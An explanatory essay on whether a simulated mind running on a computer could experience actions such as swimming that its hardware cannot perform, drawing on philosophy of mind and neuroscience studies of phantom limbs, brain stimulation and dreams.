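# Whether simulated minds can undergo experiences their hardware cannot perform

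## What does it mean to experience an action that the hardware cannot perform?

A simulated mind is a mind that a program runs on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind could be conscious, and about what it could experience if it were. For example, swimming feels like something to a person, but a computer chip cannot swim. Could a conscious mind running on that chip still experience swimming?

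Suppose a program simulates a swimmer's brain and body in a pool of simulated water. When the simulated brain sends a command to the muscles, the program calculates how the arm moves and how the water pushes back. It then calculates the signals that nerves in the skin, joints and inner ear would carry and passes them to the simulated brain, which sends the next command. This loop runs many times in every stroke. The simulated body and water relate to the swimmer's mind as a person's body and surroundings relate to the person's mind. The host hardware, the physical machine that runs the program, stays dry and still while its transistors switch.

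The swimmer's brain in this example is a whole-brain emulation, a simulation that copies the causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for building one and noted that the brain model would also need a way to interact with an environment through a body. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but researchers are working on it. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) divide the work into recording neural activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring and simulating the result. Philosophers usually argue about an ideal case instead. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) discusses the version in David Chalmers's book *Reality+*, where a program perfectly simulates every neuron, the supporting cells, the electrochemical activity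 and the blood flow.

### Experience, action and functionalism

"Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness. By the usual formula, from Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. The experience of acting is what it is like to do something, whether or not the action takes place. For a swimmer, it would include the cold, the drag of the water on the palms, the effort of the kick and the sense of being the one who is kicking.

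Performing an action is different from having the feeling of performing it. A thing swims only if it moves itself through a liquid, regardless of what, if anything, that feels like. The feeling can also occur without the movement, as dreams and phantom limbs suggest. In everyday English, though, "she experienced swimming" normally implies that she swam. If "experienced" carries that implication, a simulated swimmer experiences swimming only if simulated swimming is a kind of swimming. The narrower question is whether the simulated swimmer could have an experience that feels the way swimming feels to a person, and someone could answer yes while denying that anybody swam.

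Many philosophers who think a simulated mind could have such experiences are functionalists. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. On this account, silicon-based Martians who had a state with those causes and effects would be in pain. Some early functionalists compared the mind to a machine that follows a table of rules. Each rule specifies which state the machine enters and what output it produces, given its current state and input, and very different machines can follow the same table.

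A process's substrate is the physical material and structure in which it takes place. If minds are substrate-independent, the same mind could occur in different substrates, provided that each had the right organization. In the simulated swimmer, a functionalist would look for a state with the causes and effects that the feeling of swimming has in a person. Those causes include real water on real skin, so the functionalist has to decide whether simulated water and skin can take their place.

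### The argument for a hardware limit

The case against the swimmer's experience fits into three lines:

1. The chip cannot swim.
2. A system undergoes only what its substrate does.
3. So the simulated swimmer does not undergo swimming.

Nobody disputes that a chip cannot swim, so the argument depends on the claim about substrates, called here the substrate premise. *We are not living in a simulation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defends something close to it. According to the post, a machine must have the form of a human leg to walk as a human does, the form of a human hand to grip as a human does, and, by the same principle, the form of a human brain to experience as a human does.

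The parallel is not straightforward, because legs and hands are effectors, the parts with which a system acts on its surroundings, and a brain is not. The post also accepts that a brain in a vat, without legs or hands, could have human experiences if someone fed it artificial sensory signals. It then describes an artificial brain made of millions of tiny spark plugs, one for each dendrite (the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals). They are laid out in the shape of a brain, and a computer fires them in the order that real synapses would follow. If a model of individual synaptic discharges captured everything essential to human consciousness, as the post supposes for the sake of the example, the spark plugs would have human-like experience, and a computer that only calculated the firing order would not. The post's author suspects that the real requirements are finer and that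 the spark plugs are too crude to work. The post therefore objects to the chip because it lacks the physical form of a brain, not because it lacks limbs.

The phrase "cannot perform" therefore needs sorting out. It has at least three senses, and the substrate premise becomes a different claim in each.

### Missing limbs

In the effector sense, a chip cannot swim because it has no arms, legs or fins. The substrate premise then means that a system experiences performing an action only if its hardware performs that action.

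A human brain on its own cannot swim either. A defender of the premise will reply that the brain belongs to a larger physical system, the whole person, which can swim. That reply is fair, so the test is whether people ever have the full experience of acting while the whole person does not act. If they do, the premise is false in this sense, whatever is true of computers. A weaker claim might survive, such as that a mind must once have had a working body to know what moving feels like, but it would need separate support.

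### Missing organization

In the organization sense, the hardware lacks the physical organization that a brain has during the experience. The substrate premise is then that a system has a given experience only if its own physical activity is organized, in the relevant respects, like that of a brain having the experience.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, develops a view of this kind. He thinks nervous systems are special because they combine cell-to-cell signals with slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which fruit flies were shown a large object and a small one, each flickering at a different rate. Flies usually attend to the larger object. The experimenters used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains, associating the smaller object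 with reward. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a brain rhythm of roughly 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with that object's flicker.

The experiment links a large-scale brain rhythm to attention in an animal whose brain is very unlike a human one. It does not establish that experience needs the rhythm, since attention and experience may occur without each other, and the rhythm might accompany the important process without being part of it. Godfrey-Smith also reports a doubt from the philosopher Ned Block. Electric lights flicker around people all day, and if brain rhythms mattered so much, one would expect the flicker to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good question and leaves it open.

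If Godfrey-Smith is right about the rhythms, though, a program that calculates their values is not enough. He thinks the machine needs a version of the rhythm itself, with parts that really stand in the right physical relations to one another. So he denies that it would be enough for a computer to hold a grid of memory addresses and rapidly write into each one the voltage at the matching point of the brain.

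Campero and colleagues survey other features that philosophers and scientists have proposed. One is parallel activity. A machine that takes one step at a time can compute the same functions as a machine that takes many steps at once, but not by the same method. Another is the brain's electromagnetic field, which some researchers believe binds the color, shape and place of a thing into one experience. A third is analog processing, in which a physical quantity varies along with whatever it represents. Campero and colleagues point out that the brain's analog methods might be only its way of carrying out a function that a digital machine could carry out differently. The objection holds only if analog processing itself matters.

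Timing is the clearest example of what older functionalist models leave out. A machine table gives the order of the states but not how long each one lasts. Godfrey-Smith objects that timing plainly affects how a brain functions, and that two systems can match in timing only to some degree. On his view, the better question is how much of the brain's organization a chip has and how much is needed for experience, because it makes little sense to ask whether the chip simply has that organization or not. A partial match might give the swimmer an altered experience rather than none.

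Read this way, the argument extends beyond swimming, because a chip that lacks the organization behind the feeling of swimming probably also lacks the organization behind the taste of chocolate or the feeling of lying still. Putting the chip in a waterproof robot would let it swim but would not answer this objection. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about robots with good senses, which come closer to having a point of view but still leave the issue of the control system's physical nature. Conversely, engineers might build brain-like hardware with the right rhythms but no limbs, which would answer Godfrey-Smith but not the effector objection. Evidence about paralyzed people cannot settle the organization reading, because they still have living brains. Settling it requires a well-supported account of which physical features of brains matter to experience, and then an inspection of the machine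 to see whether it has them.

### Impossible or uncomputable actions

Hardware may also be unable to perform an action for one of two quite different reasons. Either nothing could perform it, or no computer could work it out.

Suppose the simulated swimmer moves through the water faster than light. No chip can travel at that speed, but a program can store the swimmer's position as a number and add a million kilometers to it for every simulated second, and the transistors that do the sum break no physical law. A commenter on *We are not living in a simulation* observes that turning a computer upside down during a game of *SimCity*, which simulates a town, does not make the residents fall into the sky. This example shows that the laws governing the hardware need not govern the simulated world, but it concerns simulated objects and does not show what a simulated mind would feel.

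Limits on computation are harder to escape, because the program has to compute whatever happens in the simulated world. Campero and colleagues cite a proof by Pour-El and Richards that some differential equations, which describe how systems change over time, have exact solutions that no digital computer can calculate. They also report the view of Landgrebe and Smith that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, which a digital machine can at best approximate. A milder objection is that a computer could in principle calculate a conscious mind but would take absurdly long.

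How much this matters depends on what the program has to get exactly right. Flowing water is very hard to calculate, but the program only needs to produce the signals that reach the swimmer's simulated nerves, and human skin is not sensitive enough to pick up every eddy. If the mind itself depended on something uncomputable, however, an approximation might fail altogether. Campero and colleagues consider it unsettled whether brains do anything that digital computers cannot compute, and whether consciousness would need it if they did. These questions can be tested with mathematical proofs about what computers can calculate, together with evidence about how precise the workings of a mind have to be.

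### Functionalism and digital machines

Whether the organization reading is correct is a separate question from whether functionalism is true, as Campero and colleagues explain. They discuss computational functionalism, the view that a system's computational organization determines whether it is conscious. Someone who accepts this view can still deny that any digital computer could be conscious, because they think the computation must be at least partly analog. It is also possible to reject the view and think that a digital computer could be conscious if its hardware meets certain conditions beyond computation.

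Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections by strength. They give a low rating to the objection that physical time matters, since one could widen the idea of a computation to include correct timing and build a digital machine that keeps that timing. They give the highest rating to the claim that consciousness needs analog processing, because if that is true, no digital machine can be conscious.

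Substrate independence does not settle the question either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, given substrate independence, a fast enough computer could in principle implement a human mind. A letter to Times Higher Education accused him of a conflation. The complaint is reasonable because minds might be able to exist in several materials but still need continuous fields or true parallel activity in each, which an ordinary computer would lack.

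In arguments about missing limbs and impossible feats, it is usually fair to assume that the simulated swimmer is conscious and ask whether it could have this particular experience. Under the organization reading, that assumption begs the question against Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that a mind consisting only of software could have human experience of any kind. The effector reading is the easiest to check because it does not require anyone to build a conscious machine first. A sleeping or paralyzed person already has a conscious mind and a body that is not swimming.

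## Can people experience actions their bodies cannot perform?

Researchers can test the effector reading of the substrate premise with a blood pressure cuff. In *Phantom hands*, Walsh, Gandevia and Taylor fixed each volunteer's right hand in a frame, hid the arm under a towel and inflated a cuff around the upper arm. After 30 to 40 minutes without a blood supply, the nerves below the cuff stopped working. The volunteers could then neither move the hand nor feel anything touch it, though they still had the impression that it was there. The researchers asked them to try to bend or straighten the wrist and to show any movement they felt by moving a pointer with the left hand.

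The volunteers felt the wrist move in the direction of the effort, although the muscles that move it were paralyzed. It seemed to travel further when they tried for longer, and further and faster when they tried harder. They felt a continuous movement rather than a jump to a new position. However, the volunteers knew what they were trying to do, so they may simply have pointed to where the hand ought to have gone. Pointing records a judgment, and the experiment did not measure the feeling separately. Other researchers have avoided this problem by producing the feeling in people who are not trying to move.

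### Command, copy and prediction

The usual explanation of the cuff experiment is that a brain has two sources of information about the body's movements. One is feedback from receptors in the muscles, skin and joints, which signal how far and how fast a joint has turned. The other is the brain's own command. When someone decides to bend a wrist, the command from motor areas determines which muscles contract, how strongly and for how long. Walsh and colleagues note that the idea of feeling one's own commands was unpopular for most of the last century and evidence for it has built up only recently.

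The command travels down to the muscles, but a copy of it, the efference copy, stays in the brain. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) describe how a neural process called a forward model uses this copy to predict what the movement will feel like. Physiologists call the resulting internal signal a corollary discharge. When feedback arrives from the arm, another process, the comparator, checks it against the prediction. If the two match, the person feels an ordinary movement, but if they differ, as when the hand has caught on something, the person notices.

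In the cuffed arm, the command and its copy form as usual, but the command never reaches the muscles. Because the arm is completely numb, the comparator doesn't receive the predicted feedback, but it also receives no signal that the wrist has stayed where it was. Nothing therefore contradicts the prediction, which is presumably why the volunteer feels the wrist bend.

### Stimulating the brain directly

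Christensen and colleagues tested the explanation on volunteers who kept their eyes shut and made no effort to move. They stimulated the volunteers' brains through the skull with half-second bursts of eleven magnetic pulses. The main experiment, on the arm, used a cuff and had ten participants. A second experiment, on the leg, used a spinal injection and included six people in the analysis. After each burst, the volunteers rated how strongly they had felt the limb move on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 matched the sensation from a reference burst given before the block.

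Pulses over the primary motor cortex, the main source of commands to the muscles, and the dorsal premotor cortex, just in front of it, produced more felt movement than pulses over a control area further back in the brain. The nerve block weakened the effect less for the premotor cortex than for the primary motor cortex. Before the block, every volunteer's ratings rose with the number of muscle twitches the pulses caused, as one would expect if people were feeling their muscles move. During the block, that relationship remained statistically clear in only one person in the arm experiment and in nobody in the leg experiment. The groups were small and a few twitches still got through, but volunteers sometimes gave the same rating to a burst of pulses that moved nothing as to an earlier one that had moved the limb.

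Surgeons can stimulate the brain more precisely because some patients stay awake during operations so that the team can check which areas to spare. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) applied electric current to the brains of seven such patients. A weak current in the parietal cortex, behind the motor areas, gave patients a strong urge to move a hand, arm or foot, or, when applied on the left side of the brain, to move the lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed that they had actually moved, although electrodes detected no activity in the muscles. Discover magazine quotes a 42-year-old man as saying, "My hand, my hand moved." Current in the premotor cortex made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

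Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, asked what happens when an electrical current interrupts a voluntary movement already under way. Their twelve patients, all with tumors in the left half of the brain, kept turning a small cylindrical handle with the right hand. Eight of them also kept saying "OK" while the movement was going normally and said "STOP" if they noticed any difficulty. Four of these eight received the current in the premotor cortex, and the other four received it in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and position signals from the hand. In both groups, the hand stopped completely and started again when the current ended.

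But the patients' reports were very different. They correctly said "STOP" every time when the current was in the somatosensory cortex, but when it was in the premotor cortex, they said "OK" in eight of nine trials while the hand was motionless. Fornia and colleagues excluded a few further trials in which the current also disrupted speech. They then asked four more patients about the movement immediately after the current stopped, and in all four trials the patients said they had performed it correctly. Some stroke patients have a lasting version of this condition and insist that they are moving a paralyzed limb.

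Fornia and colleagues conclude that the current disabled a comparator in the premotor cortex, so the patients never detected the mismatch between the movement they intended and the hand that had stopped. But a patient who says "OK" may feel the hand still turning, which would be an experience of acting without the action, or may just not have noticed that it stopped. The study also had no catch trials, in which a researcher pretends to stimulate or changes the task to check that the patient is monitoring the hand. Desmurget's patients are better evidence of an actual feeling of movement, since they were lying still and reported a movement that had not happened.

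The studies also disagree about the premotor cortex. Stimulating it caused a feeling without movement in Christensen's volunteers, but movement without a feeling in Desmurget's patients. Fornia and colleagues suggest that Desmurget's patients had no intention to move, so there was no copy of a command to compare with the feedback, and that the current may have reached a slightly different area. Christensen and colleagues point out that surgical patients have diseased brains. Either explanation could be right, but the substrate premise fails if the feeling can ever occur without the movement, regardless of which part of the brain produces it.

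### Movements that no wrist can make

In all of these experiments people felt movements that a healthy body could have made, but some amputees have reported feeling movements that no human body could make. Most people who lose an arm still feel it as a phantom limb, and many can move the phantom at will. Moseley and Brugger (2009), in *Interdependence of movement and anatomy persists*, asked whether people could learn to move a phantom in a way that human anatomy rules out. With the wrist bent at a right angle, a hand can turn through most of a circle but not the last quarter. Seven people who had lost an arm above the elbow tried to make the phantom hand complete the circle. According to Science News' *Redefining self, phantom self*, they practiced in their imagination for five minutes of every hour, every day, for one to four weeks, until they succeeded or gave up. Four reported success.

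Since nobody else can see a phantom hand turn, Moseley and Brugger looked for a sign of it that the participants could not easily fake. They showed them pictures of hands and asked whether each was a left or a right hand. People usually answer by mentally turning their own hand until it matches the picture, and the further they have to turn it, the longer they take. If the phantom wrist can turn full circle, there is a shortcut between positions at either end of the quarter that a real wrist cannot turn through. After the training, the participants who had learned the movement answered faster, in a way that suggested they were taking the shortcut. They did not know what the test was for, and the assessors did not have information that could have biased them. The test gives good evidence that the participants had changed how they represented the wrist, but their own reports are the only evidence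 that the movement felt like turning a real wrist.

All four said they had acquired a new kind of wrist joint, which felt like their own and under their control. Three of them also told the researchers that some movements the phantom used to make easily had become difficult, according to Science News. Moseley and Brugger explain this by the body image, the felt shape and structure of one's own body. The participants came to feel a wrist with a different structure, rather than the same wrist with an impossible movement added. A joint that suits one set of movements suits others less well, even if it exists only in the body image. The structure of the imagined wrist therefore still limited what they could feel themselves do, although the missing bones and ligaments no longer did.

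Phantom limbs do not usually move in anatomically impossible ways without this sort of training. PsyPost describes an amputee who felt his missing hand open or close whenever vibrating magnets stimulated him. The fingers always moved together and never crossed through each other or bent into impossible positions.

Some people feel a limb they never had. *Supernumerary phantom limb in a patient with basal ganglia hemorrhage* describes a man who felt an extra arm after a stroke and could move it independently of his weakened one. He could not handle chopsticks with it as skillfully as with his dominant hand, and it could not reach distant objects. The same paper cites a series of 50 stroke patients, 24 of whom had moved an extra phantom limb voluntarily. *Intentional motor phantom limb syndrome* describes another patient, in whom any attempt to move the paralyzed arm set off the feeling of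 a third one. Scans and the site of the damage suggested that the brain areas that turn an intention into a command were intact, but signals from the body could no longer get through to correct the result.

Healthy people can also learn to use an extra arm, at least in virtual reality. In *Homuncular Flexibility in Virtual Reality* (Won, Bailenson and colleagues, 2015), volunteers were given a virtual body with a third arm and learned to reach targets with it by rotating their wrists. This is weaker evidence that people can experience actions their bodies cannot perform, because the volunteers really were rotating their wrists, and someone can control an arm skillfully without feeling that it belongs to them, as a crane operator does.

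### Contractions in the stump

A defender of the premise can object that amputees' muscles are active when they move a phantom. Chateaux, Rossel and colleagues (2024), in *New insights into muscle activity associated with phantom hand movements*, placed 8 to 15 pairs of electrodes over the remaining biceps and triceps of six people who had lost an arm above the elbow. The participants opened and closed the phantom hand, or bent its fingers, and copied each movement with their intact hand so the researchers could follow it. Bursts of muscle activity in the stump started and stopped with every phantom movement. The pattern varied with the movement and from place to place within a single muscle. In seven people with both arms, the upper arm muscles did not behave this way when the hand moved.

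Chateaux and colleagues suspect that the severed nerves have grown into what is left of the arm. If so, a command to bend a finger still makes a muscle contract, but the muscle is in the upper arm. They quote a description of phantom movements as "real movements of a dematerialized [limb]." They also cite earlier work in which cutting off the stump's blood supply also cut off the feedback, and the felt movement disappeared even though the muscles could still contract. *Relieving phantom limb pain with multimodal sensory motor training* (De Nunzio, 2018) mentions an amputee whose phantom was frozen in place and whose stump muscles showed no change in activity when the amputee tried to move it.

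This does not rescue the premise as stated, because a twitch in the biceps is not the same as closing a fist. A defender could instead require only that some muscle contract and send back signals about it. The cuff experiment and the magnetic stimulation under nerve block count against this weaker requirement, because people felt movement when nearly all nerve signals to and from the limb were blocked. Walsh and colleagues add that someone who has lost an arm at the shoulder may still move phantom fingers, even though none of the relevant muscles remain.

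The results conflict, since blocking feedback abolished the feeling in amputees but not in healthy volunteers. Perhaps amputees have learned over years that a certain signal from the stump accompanies each movement of the phantom, so they might take the signal's sudden absence as evidence that the hand had not moved. That is only a guess, and the safer conclusion is that feedback contributes to the feeling and may sometimes be necessary. Even if it is necessary, the simulated swimmer differs from an amputee with a numb stump because the simulated brain does receive feedback. The remaining disagreement is over whether calculated feedback can have the same effect as feedback from a physical body.

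### Walking and swimming in dreams

Almost everyone in these experiments had moved a normal hand at some point, so the experiments cannot rule out the weaker claim that a mind must once have had a working body. People born unable to move their legs are a better test, and researchers have asked them about their dreams.

*Paraplegics walk in their dreams* (Jarrett, 2011) reports a study by Marie-Thérèse Saurat and colleagues in which 15 paraplegic people, five of them paraplegic from birth, kept dream diaries for six weeks. Fourteen of the 15 dreamed at least once of moving their legs, including all five who had never done so awake. One of the five, aged 22, dreamed of walking to a nightclub to dance. Deliberate leg movements appeared in 38.2 percent of the paraplegic group's dreams, compared with 28.7 percent of dreams among able-bodied people of the same ages. Walking made up a smaller share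 of the paraplegic group's dreamed leg movements because they dreamed more often of dancing and standing up. Both groups dreamed equally often of running, cycling and swimming.

Voss and colleagues (2011) found much the same in *Waking and dreaming*, where they compared the dreams of people born paraplegic, people born deaf and mute, and people without disabilities. They could not tell the groups' dreams apart, although they had expected the reports to show the disability, or the ways people compensate for it, if dreams simply continue waking life. Rego, Duarte and Nunes (2015), summarizing the study in *Hearing impairment and nightmares*, say that paraplegic people described the experience of moving as often as the comparison group did.

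Saurat's team proposed that humans inherit a neural program for walking, which could run in dreams even in people who have never walked. They also suggested that watching other people move activates some of the same neurons as moving oneself. They preferred this explanation for cycling, since humans could hardly have inherited a program for riding a bicycle.

Dream reports are hard to interpret because people give them after waking, in words that may not mean what a listener supposes. Someone who has never walked has learned from other people how to talk about walking. By "I was walking", they might mean that they felt their legs swing and pressure on the soles of their feet, or only that they crossed a room upright. Voss's deaf participants described talking and hearing in their dreams in the same terms as hearing people, yet one of them explained that people in a dream could talk without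 signing or speaking, as if by telepathy. If a paraplegic person's dream of walking is similar, the dreamer walks in the dream without feeling the bodily sensations of walking.

People born without a limb dream differently from what the paraplegia studies suggest. In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 182 people who had been missing part of an arm or leg since birth or early childhood. Of the 50 who were born that way and had no later surgery on the limb, 30 percent reported ever dreaming of themselves with an intact body, the lowest figure of any group. The figure was 31 percent among people who lost the limb before age three, a little over half among those who lost it between three and six, and 75 percent in a comparison group who lost a limb as adults. Diers and colleagues conclude that dreams draw on what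 people have experienced with their own bodies, and they note that few adults remember anything from before about age three.

The two kinds of study measured slightly different things. Diers and colleagues asked people to estimate what percentage of their dreams in general had featured an intact body, which is harder than writing down last night's dream. The people born without a limb said they could not remember how their body had appeared in about 70 percent of their dreams. Dreaming of an intact body also differs from dreaming of a moving one. A paraplegic person has legs, sees them and may find nothing unusual about dreaming that they move. Diers and colleagues mention that the brain may represent the sensory and motor sides of the body differently, and that seeing other people's intact bodies could influence anyone's dreams.

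Experiments on waking people who were born without a hand are consistent with the survey. Magnetic pulses over the motor cortex make an amputee's phantom hand seem to twitch. According to *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, the pulses have no such effect on people who have lacked a hand from birth and feel no phantom. But the paper also discusses a person born without either arm who did have phantom limbs. The pulses made that person feel movements, though not the quick twitches that amputees describe. So it may be possible to feel a limb move without ever having had it, but this seems uncommon, and the feeling may not be quite the same as an amputee's.

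Past experience of a body therefore probably makes a difference, and the weaker claim remains open. Even if true, it would not count against every simulated mind. A whole-brain emulation of an adult who used to swim would copy whatever traces swimming had left in that person's brain. The claim would matter more for a simulated mind with no such history, but its defender would still have to explain why growing up in a simulated body is not enough.

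### From people to chips

The human evidence is strongest for small movements and weakest for whole actions. The cuff and the magnetic pulses made people feel a limb shift under controlled conditions, but nobody in these experiments felt anything as rich as swimming, with its cold water, effort and forward motion. Dreams contain whole actions but are the hardest experiences to check. Still, one well-supported case is enough to refute the effector reading, and both the paralyzed wrist that seems to bend and Desmurget's patients provide one. A chip's lack of arms is therefore not enough reason to deny that a mind running on it could feel itself swim.

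None of this shows that a chip can replace the brain. Even in amputees, the part of the brain that served the missing hand seems to stay much as it was. NIH's *Phantom limb study rewires our understanding of the brain* reports little or no difference in brain activity before and after amputation. An algorithm trained on the earlier scans to recognize finger movements could still tell which phantom finger a person was moving. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that experience depends on the physical organization of nervous systems, can accept all of this. On his view, the phantom hand still feels real because the neural activity that accompanied the real hand continues.

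The mechanism consists of a command, a copy, a prediction and a comparison. A program can calculate all four, which a functionalist will find encouraging. But neuroscientists identified these steps by studying conscious people, and the steps help explain why someone who is already conscious feels one movement rather than another, or feels a movement that did not occur. Engineers could build the same steps into a robot arm, so that it predicted the signals from its joints and corrected its errors. That alone would give little reason to think the arm felt anything.

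## Does the experience of acting require a body and a world?

The people who felt movements that had not happened all had living bodies. The cuff numbed one arm, but the volunteer kept breathing and looking around. The simulated swimmer has no living body and no physical water to push against. Philosophers with embodied views of the mind think this could matter, because they do not believe that a brain produces experience by itself. They disagree about what the body contributes. Some emphasize the skill of moving and sensing, and others emphasize the processes that keep the body alive.

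### Perception as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world. Their account starts from what they called sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensations change when the perceiver moves. If you look at the middle of a straight line and then raise your eyes, the curvature of the line's image on the retina changes. If you walk forward, the whole image expands. Hearing follows different rules. Blinking doesn't affect what you hear, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Most scientists had assumed instead that the brain builds an internal picture of its surroundings, but nobody had explained why activity in that picture should feel like anything.

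On their theory, these rules are what make seeing different from hearing. They compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has scrambled its cables. The engineers cannot tell from a single light on the control panel whether it belongs to a camera or a robot arm, so they press buttons and watch what changes. Likewise, the signals in the optic nerve are no more visual in themselves than those in any other nerve.

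A perceiver must have mastered the rules, but this is practical knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Few people could describe how the image of a curved surface changes as they walk past it, yet they notice distortions when they put on new glasses. The perceiver must also be using this knowledge while exploring. To be visually aware of something, they must also use what they see in thinking or planning. For example, a driver deep in conversation can follow the car in front without noticing that it is red.

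The same idea applies to touch. Someone holding a bottle with a still hand gets little sensation from it but feels a whole bottle, because they know how the sensations would change if the hand slid up to the neck or down to the label. A swimmer would likewise know that pulling harder increases the pressure on the palm and that turning the hand edge-on reduces it. On this theory, the feel of the water depends on having and using that knowledge.

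In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), Clark reviews the evidence Noë offered in *Action in Perception* (2004). Some of it comes from blind people who wore a camera connected to a grid of small stimulators on the back or, in later versions, on the tongue. At first they felt only touches on the skin. After a while they reported something more like seeing, and they ducked when someone threw a ball at them. This change came only once they had begun to learn how moving the camera altered the touches.

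Clark accepts the result but not Noë's conclusion that the experience takes place in brain, body and world together. Moving the camera may have trained the brain, and the trained brain may then have been enough to produce the experience.

### Causes and constituents

This objection depends on the difference between what causes an experience and what the experience consists of. A television picture changes from moment to moment with the incoming signal, but Clark points out that the transmitter is not part of the machinery that makes the picture. Ned Block thinks the body similarly affects experience without being part of what makes it up. On his view, a person would have a given experience whenever the right brain state occurred, however it came about. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) set out to refute this view in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*

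Noë thinks an experience can consist partly of the body and the world. In an example Clark quotes, Noë suggests that rolling a liquid across the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce the flavor of wine. The liquid, the tongue and the rolling would then all belong to the physical basis of the experience. Noë also thinks experience is an activity that takes time, so he denies that an exact duplicate of his brain would experience anything if it existed for only an instant.

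If Block is right, it doesn't matter where the swimmer's sensory signals come from, as long as they put the simulated brain in the right state. If Noë is right, the swimmer also needs something that counts as a body and something that counts as water.

### What a vat would have to do

The usual argument for Block's view is that a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as before if it got the signals a body would send. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what the vat would have to do for this to work.

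Keeping a brain alive in a vat would take more than a tank of nutrients. Blood flow in the brain rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons, so the vat would need a circulation system that constantly adjusts to local demand. Much of that demand comes from activity the brain generates itself, which an outside operator could not schedule in advance. The brain and the vat would therefore have to regulate each other, as a brain and its body do.

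The vat would also have to supply sensations. To imitate sight, a device would need to stimulate every fiber of the optic nerve and update the pattern in step with the brain's commands to move the eyes. Thompson and Cosmelli cite Daniel Dennett's argument that even the fastest computer could not calculate these patterns, and that there are too many possible movements to store the patterns beforehand. They conclude that the best and probably only solution is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it can control, "synthetic, not virtual."

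By this point the vat has become a substitute body. Thompson and Cosmelli use "body" to mean a system that sustains itself and controls its own sensory and motor contact with the outside world, so it need not be made of flesh. They infer that science should not try to explain consciousness by the brain alone, since nobody can separate the brain's contribution from the body's.

This is a good reason to distrust the vat argument against embodied views, but it doesn't show that the body is part of the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli allow that experience might never vary without some difference in the brain, even if nobody could explain it without mentioning the body. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks experience, and that people can still feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that everyone in such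 studies is already conscious, so the studies help explain why a person feels one thing rather than another, but not why the person is conscious at all. They think the rest of the body matters for explaining why someone is conscious at all.

### Clark's reply

Clark agrees that the brain in a vat doesn't settle whether experience requires a body. He imagines a patient who has lost the brain area for seeing motion and a vat that performs its function. The patient sees motion again, but nobody would conclude that the area plays no part in normal sight. Similarly, a vat that does everything a body does cannot show that bodies are unnecessary.

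He also refuses to rely on dreams or on the sensations that surgeons produce with electrodes. Some experiences may occur without help from the body while others need it. Feeling a cuffed wrist move therefore does not settle whether a brain could produce the whole experience of swimming by itself.

Clark thinks the best argument on Noë's side combines two claims. The first is that the brain, body and world affect one another so continuously that nobody can separate their contributions. The second is that some experiences need a sequence of brain states that only this interaction can produce, just as an orchestra might be unable to play in a certain way without its conductor.

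Clark's answer relies on the view, held by some neuroscientists, that conscious experience depends on groups of neurons firing together with millisecond precision. Muscles and other body parts are too slow to take part in this. Clark borrows from Chris Eliasmith the idea that the body is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. The body can therefore drive the brain through a sequence of states, but only the brain is fast enough to produce the experience. Clark concludes that the machinery of consciousness is "probably" all in the head, or at least in the central nervous system.

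Thompson and Cosmelli object that light gets through the eye in a fraction of the time the brain takes to build a coordinated response. This misses the point, because a signal can arrive promptly and still have lost its fastest changes. Their better objection is that Clark treats perception as a state inside the head, which they deny. Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, argues that Clark's appeal to speed is poorly grounded and that foreseeable technology will undermine it. Clark partly concedes this in a footnote, where he limits his result to ordinary people "circa 2009" and allows that a fast enough link between brains and machines could change it.

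Clark's argument also depends on the theory about millisecond timing, which is unsettled. If the theory is true, lacking a physical body would make little difference to the simulated swimmer's experience. The simulated arms and water would matter as sources of signals to the simulated brain, and the experience would depend directly on that brain. Clark's argument does not address whether a simulated brain can have experiences at all.

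### No body, a recording and a closed loop

Suppose the program simulates only the swimmer's brain, with no body, water or incoming signals. Block could say that it would still feel like swimming if the simulated brain happened to enter the right state, as a sleeper's brain may do in a dream. Thompson and Cosmelli compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. The stomach could go through all its usual internal states without digesting anything, and they think the brain would likewise experience nothing. The comparison is persuasive only if experience, like digestion, involves something outside the organ, and Block denies that. In practice, a simulated brain might also soon stop working normally without the constant signals a human brain gets from the heart, lungs and gut.

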